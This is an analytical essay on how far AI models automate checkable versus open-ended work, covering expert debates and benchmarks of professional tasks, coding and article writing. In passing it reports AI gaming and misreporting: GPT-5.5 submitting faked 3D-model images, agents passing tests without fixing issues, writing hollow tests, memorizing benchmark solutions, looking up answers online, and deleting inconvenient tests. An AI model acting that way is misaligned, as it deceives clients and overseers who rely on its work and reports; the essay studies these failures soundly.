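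Piecemeal training can also pay for itself. *Automation's Asymptote*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, relays the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that even very inefficient training makes economic sense when billions of sessions reuse what the model learned. If an environment costs $20,000 and the resulting skill saves a user one cent in each of 100 million sessions, the total saving is $1 million. The return looks much worse for a task that few people need, or one that changes each time, as reporting does.

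### Amodei's case for broad carry-over

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects skill learned on checkable work to carry over broadly. In an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he gives a 90% chance that within ten years AI will amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". His remaining doubt is partly about events such as an invasion of Taiwan and partly about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He has no such doubt about programming, where he expects models to do the whole job within one or two years.

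Amodei argues from the history of language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of literary text, and skill at predicting that text didn't carry over well to other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad collection of web pages, and models then began to do things nobody had taught them. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, a model would continue the pattern, which amounts to a crude linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and now to many other tasks. On this view, developers build a broad range of environments because they don't need one for every skill.

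The analogy is imperfect because reinforcement learning can only expand to tasks that someone has found a way to score. Next-word prediction can be scored on any text, so broader training on text included novels and news reports. Adding spreadsheets and web browsing to mathematics and code makes reinforcement learning broader, but all the new tasks may still be checkable. GPT-2 is good evidence that breadth helps with unfamiliar tasks of the kinds that training covers, but weaker evidence that it helps with kinds of work that training leaves out.

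Patel raised a related objection by asking why it would matter which tasks are verifiable if the models really generalize. Amodei replied that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't", and that this is why he is almost sure. He gave no example or measurement. He can imagine a partial failure, in which models do all the verifiable work and many of their skills carry over, but they still can't do some open-ended work. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with him, and adds that models work less well on tasks unlike those in their training. A small loss of quality would matter little in an internal memo but could matter a great deal in an article, because an editor who publishes one submission in five will reject a draft that falls just short.

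Researchers could test the claim directly by taking two copies of a model, training one further on code and mathematics alone, and asking editors to compare articles by both without knowing which copy wrote which. If Amodei is right, the editors should clearly prefer the articles by the copy with the extra training. Progress in released models can't settle the question, because developers train them on code, rubrics and human preferences together.

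### Reed's case for piecemeal progress

Reed thinks carry-over from reinforcement learning is weak. He complains that each of Amodei's answers to Patel falls back on the comparison with GPT-2, and says that if the newer training did generalize well, AI companies would have done a better job of showing it by now. Companies often keep training results private, which weakens this argument. But broad carry-over would be an excellent selling point, so their failure to show it clearly is still some evidence for Reed's view.

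Reed mainly disputes the idea that automated AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence, but the argument rests on a claim about ordinary work. Reed holds that models become good at what they practise and that developers lack the material for practising most jobs. The internet is full of advice on raising money for a company, but has no record of the steps that founders and investors took to close a deal. Reed compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Code is the exception, because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed adds that learning far more from each example would not help a model where there are no examples.

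Articles fall partly on each side of this divide. Archives hold millions of them, and the text is the product, so in that respect writing resembles code. But an archive leaves out the reporter's notes, the phone calls that led nowhere and the paragraphs the editor cut, whereas a code repository usually keeps a history of every change. If Reed is right, models should write fluent articles from good notes and be much worse at getting the notes. Software products have a similar gap. The repository of a court-booking app contains the code but not the conversations with tennis clubs that determined what the app should do.

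Reed doubts that developers could simulate the missing experience, for two reasons. The first is that models could game the reward, since automatic graders already accept code that a project's maintainers would reject. The second is that some information doesn't exist until people act, an argument Reed traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek. For example, no simulation can contain the price that tennis clubs will pay for a new app, because the clubs haven't yet decided how much to pay.

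The second reason seems too strong for most work. Editors also choose articles before anyone has read them, and they do it tolerably well because they have seen how readers responded to earlier ones. A model with similar records could make similar guesses. Like people, it would do worst with an app or article unlike anything before it. Reed accepts that using AI throughout the economy would eventually supply the data, if customers agree to share it. So even if he is right about everything else, AI would still acquire open-ended skills, though slowly and at great expense.

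### Shipper's case that people set the frame

Dan Shipper runs Every, a company of almost 30 people that publishes articles, makes software and automates as much of its own work as it can. In Every's *After Automation* (2026), he argues that models perform well inside a frame set by a person, meaning the instructions and the assumptions behind them about what matters. He also argues that cheap work inside the frame creates more demand for people who can set new frames.

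Shipper's best example is a test that Every built from one of its products, a document editor. He had made the editor by describing what he wanted to an AI agent, and the editor kept breaking until a senior engineer repaired it. In the test, an agent gets the broken code and a request to plan a rewrite from first principles. GPT-5.5 scored 62 out of 100 on its best run, about 30 points more than Claude Opus 4.7, while human senior engineers score in the high 80s or low 90s. But the prompt already contains the most valuable decision, which is that the code needs rewriting. Shipper estimates that the score would fall almost to zero if the request were only to fix the recurring errors, because the agent would patch them one at a time.

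Shipper expects models to reach the human range on this test within a year, and later to learn when a rewrite is needed. People would then move on to another decision that models can't yet make. He thinks this would continue even with much more capable systems, since a person would still have to choose the goal. But by that stage his argument no longer depends on any skill that models lack. People could set every goal and still do very little of the work, like a client who commissions a house and leaves the design to an architect.

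The gain in output therefore depends largely on how much expert time the frame takes. An editor who can type "the main street, 3,000 words" and get a publishable article has automated far more than one who must first write two pages of instructions. Reusing a frame also reduces the expert time needed for each piece. One of Every's systems for making slide presentations costs $62 in model use per presentation and contains 24 sets of instructions and 18 scripts, which is a lot of framing for one presentation but not for a thousand similar ones. Reuse saves less time on articles if each story needs a new frame.

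### Two tests of professional work

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers tasks from many occupations, including law, compliance and software development. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. According to Every, when the benchmark came out, GPT-5 matched or beat the human 40.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 49%. By May 2026, the best models had reached about 85%.

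One task shows what Shipper means by a frame. The model plays an auditor and receives a spreadsheet of measures used to monitor financial crime. The instructions specify a 90% confidence level and a 10% tolerable error rate for the sample, which must include measures that changed by more than 20% between quarters. They also name the business units with past problems and describe the layout of the finished file. Making these decisions is much of what an experienced auditor is paid to do.

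The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on the July 2026 results, its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on the job site Upwork and were together worth more than $144,000. They cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production, data analysis and web applications. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human reviewers compare its work with a professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects for which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

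| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Tasks from many occupations | Complete freelance projects |
| Success | The result matches or beats a professional's | A reasonable client would accept the result |
| Best score at launch | 49% | 2.5% |
| Later best score | About 85% (May 2026) | 16.1% (July 2026) |

Claude Fable 5 achieved the 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 projects, but its rate would still have been 14.6% if it had failed all the remaining ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

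These numbers help assess the "growing chasm" that Kapoor and colleagues see between verifiable and open-ended work. Their own main evidence comes from AI research, where expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by leading agents. That supports the claim that a chasm exists, but a first round of tests can't show that it is growing. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index allow a comparison over time, but an imperfect one, because people judge the results in both. The gap between the best scores grew from about 47 percentage points to about 69. It shrank as a ratio, though, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold while the best on GDPval didn't even double. The gap also can't keep growing in points for long, because the best GDPval score can rise by only 15 more. The evidence that the gap is large is therefore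 much stronger than the evidence that it will last.

### Why the scores differ so much

Much of the difference probably comes from how success is judged. A model's flawed report can beat a person's flawed report in a comparison, but a client who needs a usable product may reject both, because a small fault in one file can make an otherwise excellent project unusable. If a project has ten essential requirements and a model meets each one with a probability of 85%, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 20% of the time (0.85^10).

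Missing context matters too. The auditor's instructions settle most questions that might arise, whereas a freelance brief probably leaves more to the freelancer's judgment. A person unsure what the client meant by "modern" could look at the client's other products or just ask. Missing context is a problem for open-ended work in general, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, also found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

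Outside programming, the length of a task is a less reliable guide to its difficulty for models. METR's measure of progress assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, which holds for programming. 新智元 reports that this pattern broke down in the Remote Labor Index. Models can also score highly on long tasks. In *APEX Benchmarks*, a leaderboard from Mercor, a company that builds such tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on banking, law and consulting tasks that take professionals several hours.

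The medium may matter more. Many of the freelance projects involve three-dimensional models, drawings, video or sound, and the files come in 72 formats. An agent that can't see that a staircase ends in a wall will fail an architecture project even if its judgment is otherwise good. The low automation rate therefore partly reflects agents' trouble with visual material and specialist software, so it is a poor guide to how well they can write articles and a somewhat better guide to how well they can build software with a visual interface.

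The setup around the model also affects the score. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would, compared it with the brief and sent it back for correction. The Center credits this loop with turning extra spending into better work. Each project also had a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its prices are higher. So the rise from 2.5% reflects better checking and more spending as well as better models. The loop is also the closest thing in these results to evidence that self-correction helps outside code, although the developers built the checking into the setup instead of relying on the model to do it unprompted.

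The Center tried replacing human reviewers with AI reviewers calibrated on older models. The AI reviewers ranked the new models roughly correctly, but overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a three-dimensional model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. A developer who used these AI reviewers to score freelance projects during training would reward such fakes.

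Finally, the people who build a benchmark choose how hard it is. Shipper says they want tasks on which current models do badly but can still make visible progress. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields in which they expect the most advanced models to earn money soonest, including chip design and cybersecurity, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%. So a single score, whether 12% or 85%, does not measure the share of professional work that AI can do. Changes in scores on one benchmark over time are more informative, as long as the setup stays the same.

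### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

All these scores are averages. An average of 85% could mean that a model always succeeds on 85% of tasks, or that it succeeds 85% of the time on every task. In the first case, a company can hand over the tasks that the model always gets right, but in the second, it has to supervise the model on every task.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this kind of consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*, using questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote 544 prompts in groups of four, each with a question and three close variants. They compared how often 18 models succeeded at least once with how often they succeeded every time.

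If a model has probability p of success on each try, and the tries are independent, the two measures over k tries are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If each try has a 97% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in four tries is over 99.99%, while the chance that all four succeed is 88.5%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and with four tries they had at least one success in every group. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right across repeated tries and all the variants, they solved only 85.8% of the groups on average. The best of the five solved 92.4%. Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The weakest model could solve nearly every group given four tries, but solved only 18.6% consistently, which suggests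 that running a cheap model unattended to save money is risky.

These failures are not a fair sample of easy work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they favoured failures that people would find absurd. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so models are probably more consistent when they work only with text. But the result is more worrying in one respect, because the models were inconsistent even though every question had a definite answer.

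An automatic check can make up for a lot of inconsistency. Suppose a model repairs the invoicing software correctly on only a quarter of its tries. Given eight tries and a reliable test, it will produce at least one correct repair about 90% of the time, and the test will identify it. If a quarter of the same model's articles are publishable, eight drafts will also include at least one good article about 90% of the time. But without an automatic check, a draft picked at random is good only 25% of the time, and an editor has to read the drafts to find a good one.

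An agent working unsupervised has to succeed every time, because nobody is there to choose between its attempts or catch the bad ones. If it handles 100 invoices overnight and has a 97% chance of getting each one right, it will finish without a mistake about one night in twenty. To finish without a mistake nine nights in ten, it would need a 99.9% chance on each invoice. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If they occur mostly in a recognizable type of invoice, such as those in a foreign currency, the company can send that type to a person and leave the rest to the agent.

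## Building software: what passing the tests leaves out

A company can let an agent handle its invoices unsupervised only if something reliable catches the mistakes. Programmers have many automatic checks for catching mistakes, but most apply to only a few of the steps between an idea and a product that people use. The table divides building the court-booking app into eight steps.

| Step | What an automatic check can cover | What it leaves open |
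|---|---|---|
| Finding what users need | Almost nothing before release; later, counts of bookings and cancellations | Whether clubs want the app at all |
| Specification (writing down what the app should do) | Contradictions between rules, if someone writes the rules formally | Whether members should be able to book for guests |
| Design (dividing the app into parts) | Speed when a thousand simulated players book at once | How hard it will be to add a second sport |
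| Coding | Whether the code runs and passes the tests | Cases that nobody thought of; whether the code is clear |
| Testing | Whether the tests fail on faulty code; how much of the code they run | Whether they test the behaviour that matters |
| Review | Formatting and known security flaws | Whether the change belongs in the app |
| Release | Whether the new version installs and responds | Whether players can find the new button |
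| Upkeep | Whether the old tests still pass | Whether the old tests still describe what the app should do |

The steps overlap in practice, since the developers may return to the specification when a club complains after release. Most benchmarks of AI programming begin with a written description of one problem in an existing program, so people have already done the first three steps. These benchmarks end when the tests pass, so they leave out the last three.

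### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The industry's standard benchmark of this kind was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). An agent gets an issue (a report of a fault or missing feature) and the project's code from before a person resolved it. Two sets of hidden tests then run on the agent's patch, or change to the code. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, and the second checks that everything else still works.

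An open-source project also has maintainers, who decide which changes go in. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers would accept the patches that pass the tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, covering 95 of the 500 issues, and either accepted each one or requested changes. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which made the patches easier to accept.

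For comparison, the maintainers reviewed 47 patches by human programmers, all of which the projects had in fact merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections therefore reflect one reviewer's taste or a change in standards, and METR adjusts for this by dividing:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{\text{share of AI patches accepted}}{\text{share of human patches accepted}}$$

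If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted acceptance is 34/68, or 50%. A model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would get 100%.

The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score after adjustment, and 35 points below without it. Together, these gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues, while maintainers accepted about 23% of its patches, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

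The size of the gap is less certain than METR's margins of error suggest, because they don't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points. The adjustment also assumes that reviewers are as likely to reject a good AI patch by mistake as a good human one. But the gap remains under any plausible baseline, and it was present in each of the three projects.

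METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. The mildest was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignores the project's conventions. Patches that broke other code, or that passed the tests without resolving the issue, were more serious. The tax bug shows how a patch can pass the tests and still deserve rejection. An agent could leave the double tax in place and subtract the excess just before the invoice prints. The $100 invoice would come to $120 and the test would pass, but the next programmer to change the tax rate would have to find and understand both calculations.

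The reasons patches fell short changed as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly resolving the issue. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. AI developers can evidently improve their models' code in ways that tests don't measure, though different developers may do so at different times and to different degrees.

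METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a new change, and they might have recognized some of the old human patches. METR also expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so the study provides little evidence about current ones.

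The study also gives only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only models that led the field when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1).

### How much work remains

In a smaller study from August 2025, METR estimated how long it would take to finish what an agent had started. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue. The model's code passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the pull requests by hand and found that none was ready to merge.

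| Problem | Passed the tests (4 pull requests) | Failed the tests (11 pull requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting | 75% | 73% |
| Other faults of quality | 50% | 64% |

Apart from problems with the main function, the problems were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed. Four pull requests are too few to be sure, but we would expect this result if the tests measure only the main function.

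METR estimated that a programmer would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing pull request ready to merge, a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole job. On that estimate, an agent that passes the tests saves up to two thirds of the work, before counting the time to read its code. The estimates are rough because the people who made them hadn't written the original code. The two projects also have hundreds of contributors and need strict standards, but someone writing a booking app alone might skip the documentation and merge the code at once.

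### When the tests are wrong

METR's maintainers found that the tests accepted code they should have rejected. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the tests also rejected code that worked, and it stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 tries. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

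In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. One issue asked for an improvement to a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests tried to load a function called get_annotation, which the human programmer had happened to create. A working solution that gave the function another name would fail before the tests checked anything else. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered additional work that the problem description didn't mention. In one case, the human programmer had resolved three issues in a single change, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested all three.

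OpenAI's other reason was contamination. The problems and their solutions are public, so models see some of them in training. On one issue, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description didn't specify, but GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the software had added such a setting around version 4.1. Given only the ID of another issue, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the issue's text and the human fix, down to the line numbers.

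The audit makes very high scores on this benchmark hard to interpret. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed, so a model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score 84%. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, so the model solved at least roughly 60 of the flawed problems. It may have guessed some of the hidden requirements from the style of the surrounding code, but an obvious alternative explanation is that it had memorized solutions.

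The audit also bears on METR's study, which assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on a small sample and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's much higher figure, because OpenAI's problems were chosen because a strong model kept failing them, and code can work without being good enough to merge. But if the tests wrongly reject more patches than METR's sample suggests, the true gap between tests and maintainers is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

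OpenAI recommended that developers use a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. It later withdrew that advice too, after its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. On the 731 public tasks, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and engineers who reviewed them separately, five to a task, put the figure at 34.1%. Some tests were again too strict. Others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete version could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model fails only 20% of all tasks, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

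According to OpenAI, the tests are strict because a programmer who adds tests to a pull request writes them to confirm one particular change, not to recognize every acceptable way of making it. Even a well-specified repair is slightly open-ended, and a new feature is more so, because the programmer has to choose names, messages and structure. The more of these choices there are, the more good solutions a fixed set of tests will reject.

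### Grading code as a maintainer would

The nearest thing to a repeat of METR's study with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they look after, along with the criteria for merging a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Each task took a maintainer over 40 hours, so the whole set took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Programs check some of the criteria and a language model checks the others.

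| Quality | How FrontierCode checks it | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| The code does what the task asks | Hidden tests | Program |
| The same, where solutions vary widely | A model first adapts the tests to the names and messages in the solution | Model, then program |
| Nothing else breaks; formatting is correct | The project's own commands | Program |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | The tests must fail on the old code | Program |
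| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a reading of the changes | Program, sometimes with a model |
| The code is readable and follows conventions | Comparison with written criteria | Model |

Adapting the tests solves the get_annotation problem because a solution no longer fails for using a different name. Running the agent's own tests on the old code identifies any that would have passed without the agent's changes. Only readability and convention depend entirely on a judge model, so much of what METR's maintainers complained about can be partly checked once an expert has spent a week on it.

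Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would not merge code that failed them. A solution that fails even one scores zero. In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the screen. Users would see the same text, so a test of the program's output could not have caught the fault. But if a programmer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the remaining lines would not reach the file. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

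When FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode that same month, compared with about 80% on SWE-bench Pro. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks, according to Cognition data listed on the website LLM Reference.

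That score isn't strictly comparable with the 34.3%, because it comes from a revised version of the test, which Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes as giving zero to runs that looked up solutions online. The improvement in four months is still large. The score can also understate the share of acceptable solutions, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style. That share must be at least as high as the score, so Claude Opus 5.5 wrote mergeable code on more than half of its attempts at these tasks. This conclusion depends on the written criteria reflecting the judgment of the maintainers, who, unlike METR's, didn't read the solutions themselves. Cognition has already replaced the test with a second version.

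On more ordinary work, scores are higher and costs are low. In November 2026, the best setup on a benchmark run by the makers of the programming language Kotlin resolved 75.3% of tasks, averaging 84 cents and nine minutes per task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 resolved 68.0%, averaging 22 cents.

### Testing, review and upkeep in public projects

Benchmarks usually stop at the pull request. Public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, show what happens around it and afterwards.

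Agents write tests as well as code. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak explicit checks or none. A test without an explicit check runs the code and passes unless the program crashes. For the invoicing software, such a test would create the $100 invoice and pass even if the total came to $144. Banik classified each change by its wording, so the figure may include changes that only adjusted the setup of a sound test. Even so, passing tests are poor evidence that the code works when the same agent wrote both.

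Maintainers don't always catch what the tests miss. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches that agents wrote to make programs faster. Nine gave no significant speedup or made the program slower on its main workload. For most of the patches, the added tests also passed on the old, slow code, which FrontierCode's rules would not allow. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs the tests didn't cover.

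Agents often review other agents' code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 12,975 of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had a recorded review. For 7,625 of those, or 59%, all the reviewers were agents. A maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment, so people probably read more of the changes than the records show.

Faults that reviewers miss have to be fixed later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10% of human changes needed one, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The difference is modest, and the agent that wrote the original change also wrote 70% of the fixes, so the extra repairs need not take much human time. Knowing which changes to check is harder, because those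 that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the others when the maintainers merged them.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) also found that agents are less likely than people to change or delete existing tests. This is sometimes good, since an agent that deletes an inconvenient test has gamed its reward. But tests go out of date. If the tennis clubs start letting doubles partners share a booking, the test that no two players can reserve the same court has to change. Someone has to notice this, and a program can't tell whether a test is failing because the code is wrong or because the test is out of date.

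Comparisons between agents and people can mislead if they mix projects with different standards. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), which covers the files that set up servers and networks, maintainers merged 87.4% of pull requests with undisclosed agent involvement and 78.9% of human ones. Within the same project, however, the agents' pull requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged. Their overall rate was higher because the agents had done much of their work in projects that accept nearly everything.

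### Whole programs built by agents

A repair to an existing project changes a small part of what people have already designed. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave AI agents a much larger task: writing a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions for a processor. Working in parallel, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote some 100,000 lines of code in about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system and passed about 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

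Carlini mainly built the tests and the system in which the agents worked. He put a lot of effort into the tests because the agents would otherwise have solved the wrong problem. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter checks that ran on every change.

The compiler produced slower programs than GCC, the established free compiler, does with all optimizations switched off. It also relied on GCC for a small piece of code that Linux needs when it starts, and it could not yet replace an ordinary compiler for every project. Carlini judged its source code reasonable but well below what an expert would write.

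The project depended heavily on earlier human work. Decades of use have settled what a C compiler should do, and programmers had already written large test suites for compilers. Carlini also needed GCC as a reference program to divide the debugging among the agents. When they tried to compile Linux, they all ran into the same fault and got in each other's way. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler the rest. If Linux failed to run, the fault lay in the files that the new compiler had handled, so different agents could search different files.

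*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presents evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks. These tasks also have a reference, since the agent has to rebuild an existing program that it can run but whose code it can't read. The agent can give the original and its own version the same input and compare the results as often as it likes.

The court-booking app has no such reference, except where it copies an existing service. An agent could reproduce a rival app's calendar this way, and much of the app might well consist of such familiar parts. But the agent can't learn by comparison whether a club should charge for late cancellations, or what the app should do that its rivals don't. These two cases therefore give strong evidence that agents can handle large programs when the target already exists, but much less evidence about products whose makers still have to work out what to build.

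### Uneven results within engineering

Performance also varies between engineering tasks within a single company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of assignments to monitor training runs for problems, but only 25% of assignments to write code for running and serving finished models. The estimates cover 1 August to 18 October 2026.

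Agents also succeed less often on longer assignments. In October, they completed 46% of the research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. The agents have improved more than these figures suggest if researchers now delegate harder work, and less if researchers have learned which work suits agents.

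Checkability doesn't obviously explain the difference between 79% and 25%. Code for serving models should be among the easier kinds to check, because a program can measure how fast a model responds to users and compare its answers with those of an older version. This code also has to work with specialized hardware and many other parts of a large system, and an agent may lack the necessary knowledge or access. Monitoring may be easy partly because most runs have nothing wrong with them. A developer deciding what to delegate would therefore need success rates for the particular kind of work, even within routine engineering.

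## Writing articles: which parts can be checked

Like the court-booking app, an article passes through several steps before anyone uses it. The table shows which checks are possible at each step for the article on the town's main street. The judge models in the third column can read for meaning, but they make systematic mistakes.

| Step | What a program can check | What a judge model can check | What needs an expert or readers |
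|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | Whether the magazine has covered it before | Whether it fits the magazine's written guidelines | Whether the town needs this article now |
| Gathering sources | Whether cited documents exist | Whether a document is relevant | Whether an important source is missing |
| Reporting | Whether a recording contains the quotation | Whether the reporter missed an obvious question | Whether the shopkeeper remembered correctly |
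| Selecting | The number of words | Whether each paragraph relates to the subject | What the reader can do without |
| Arguing | The arithmetic | Contradictions and claims without evidence | Whether the explanation for the closures is right |
| Drafting | Spelling and repeated phrases | Whether the sentences are clear | Whether people enjoy reading it |
| Fact-checking | Names and dates that a database holds | Whether a source supports a claim | Facts that nobody has written down |
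| Editing | Whether the quotations are unchanged | Whether the new version dropped a point | Whether the new version is better |

Programs can check some details at every step, but nothing more. A good test suite can largely settle whether an invoice repair works, whereas an article could pass every check in the second column and still be unpublishable. Mistakes in reporting are especially hard to catch later. If the butcher gives the wrong year for the shop's closure, a program will find the quotation in the recording, and a judge model will mark the article as supported by the recording.

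### From earnings reports to research agents

Early computer-written news needed little judgment. In 2014, the Associated Press, a news agency, began to automate its reports on company earnings. Software took figures such as profit and revenue from a data feed and put them into sentence templates. Output rose from about 300 reports a quarter to more than 3,000. People had already decided which facts to include and in what order, so the main thing left to check was the numbers.

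Language models made templates unnecessary. STORM, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2024, writes an encyclopedia-style article from a title. It uses Wikipedia articles on related subjects to find different perspectives on the topic, then simulates conversations by generating questions from each perspective and answering them from web pages. It turns the answers into an outline and writes the article with citations. Wikipedia editors who evaluated the articles found that bias carried over from the sources and that STORM sometimes connected unrelated facts, faults that checking whether the cited pages exist would not catch.

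General agents, which decide for themselves what to search for and read, now do much of this work. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, compared nine AI systems with human writers on literature reviews, which summarize the research on a subject. They had 105 researchers with experience of writing AI papers compare pairs of anonymous drafts on topics they knew, and collected about 3,000 judgments. AI drafts won 208 (23%) of the 904 comparisons with human drafts that had a clear winner. Systems built specifically for literature reviews also ranked below the human writers.

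The best AI system was GPT-5.2 working as an agent. Its rating, calculated from the comparisons much as chess ratings are, shows where it fell short. On the usual scale, a writer rated d points below another should win this share of their comparisons:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

| Quality | Human lead over GPT-5.2 (points) | Share that GPT-5.2 should win |
|---|---|---|
| Support for claims | 29 | 46% |
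| Coverage of the literature | 155 | 29% |
| Structure | 180 | 26% |
| Suggestions for research | 249 | 19% |
| Overall usefulness | 220 | 22% |

GPT-5.2 came close to the human writers in citing sources that support its claims, which is one of the easier qualities to check. It did much worse on structure and on suggestions for research, which depend more on judgment. Coverage fits this pattern less well, because a program can check whether a review cites the papers on a list, but someone who knows the field has to draw up the list.

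### One writer's trial

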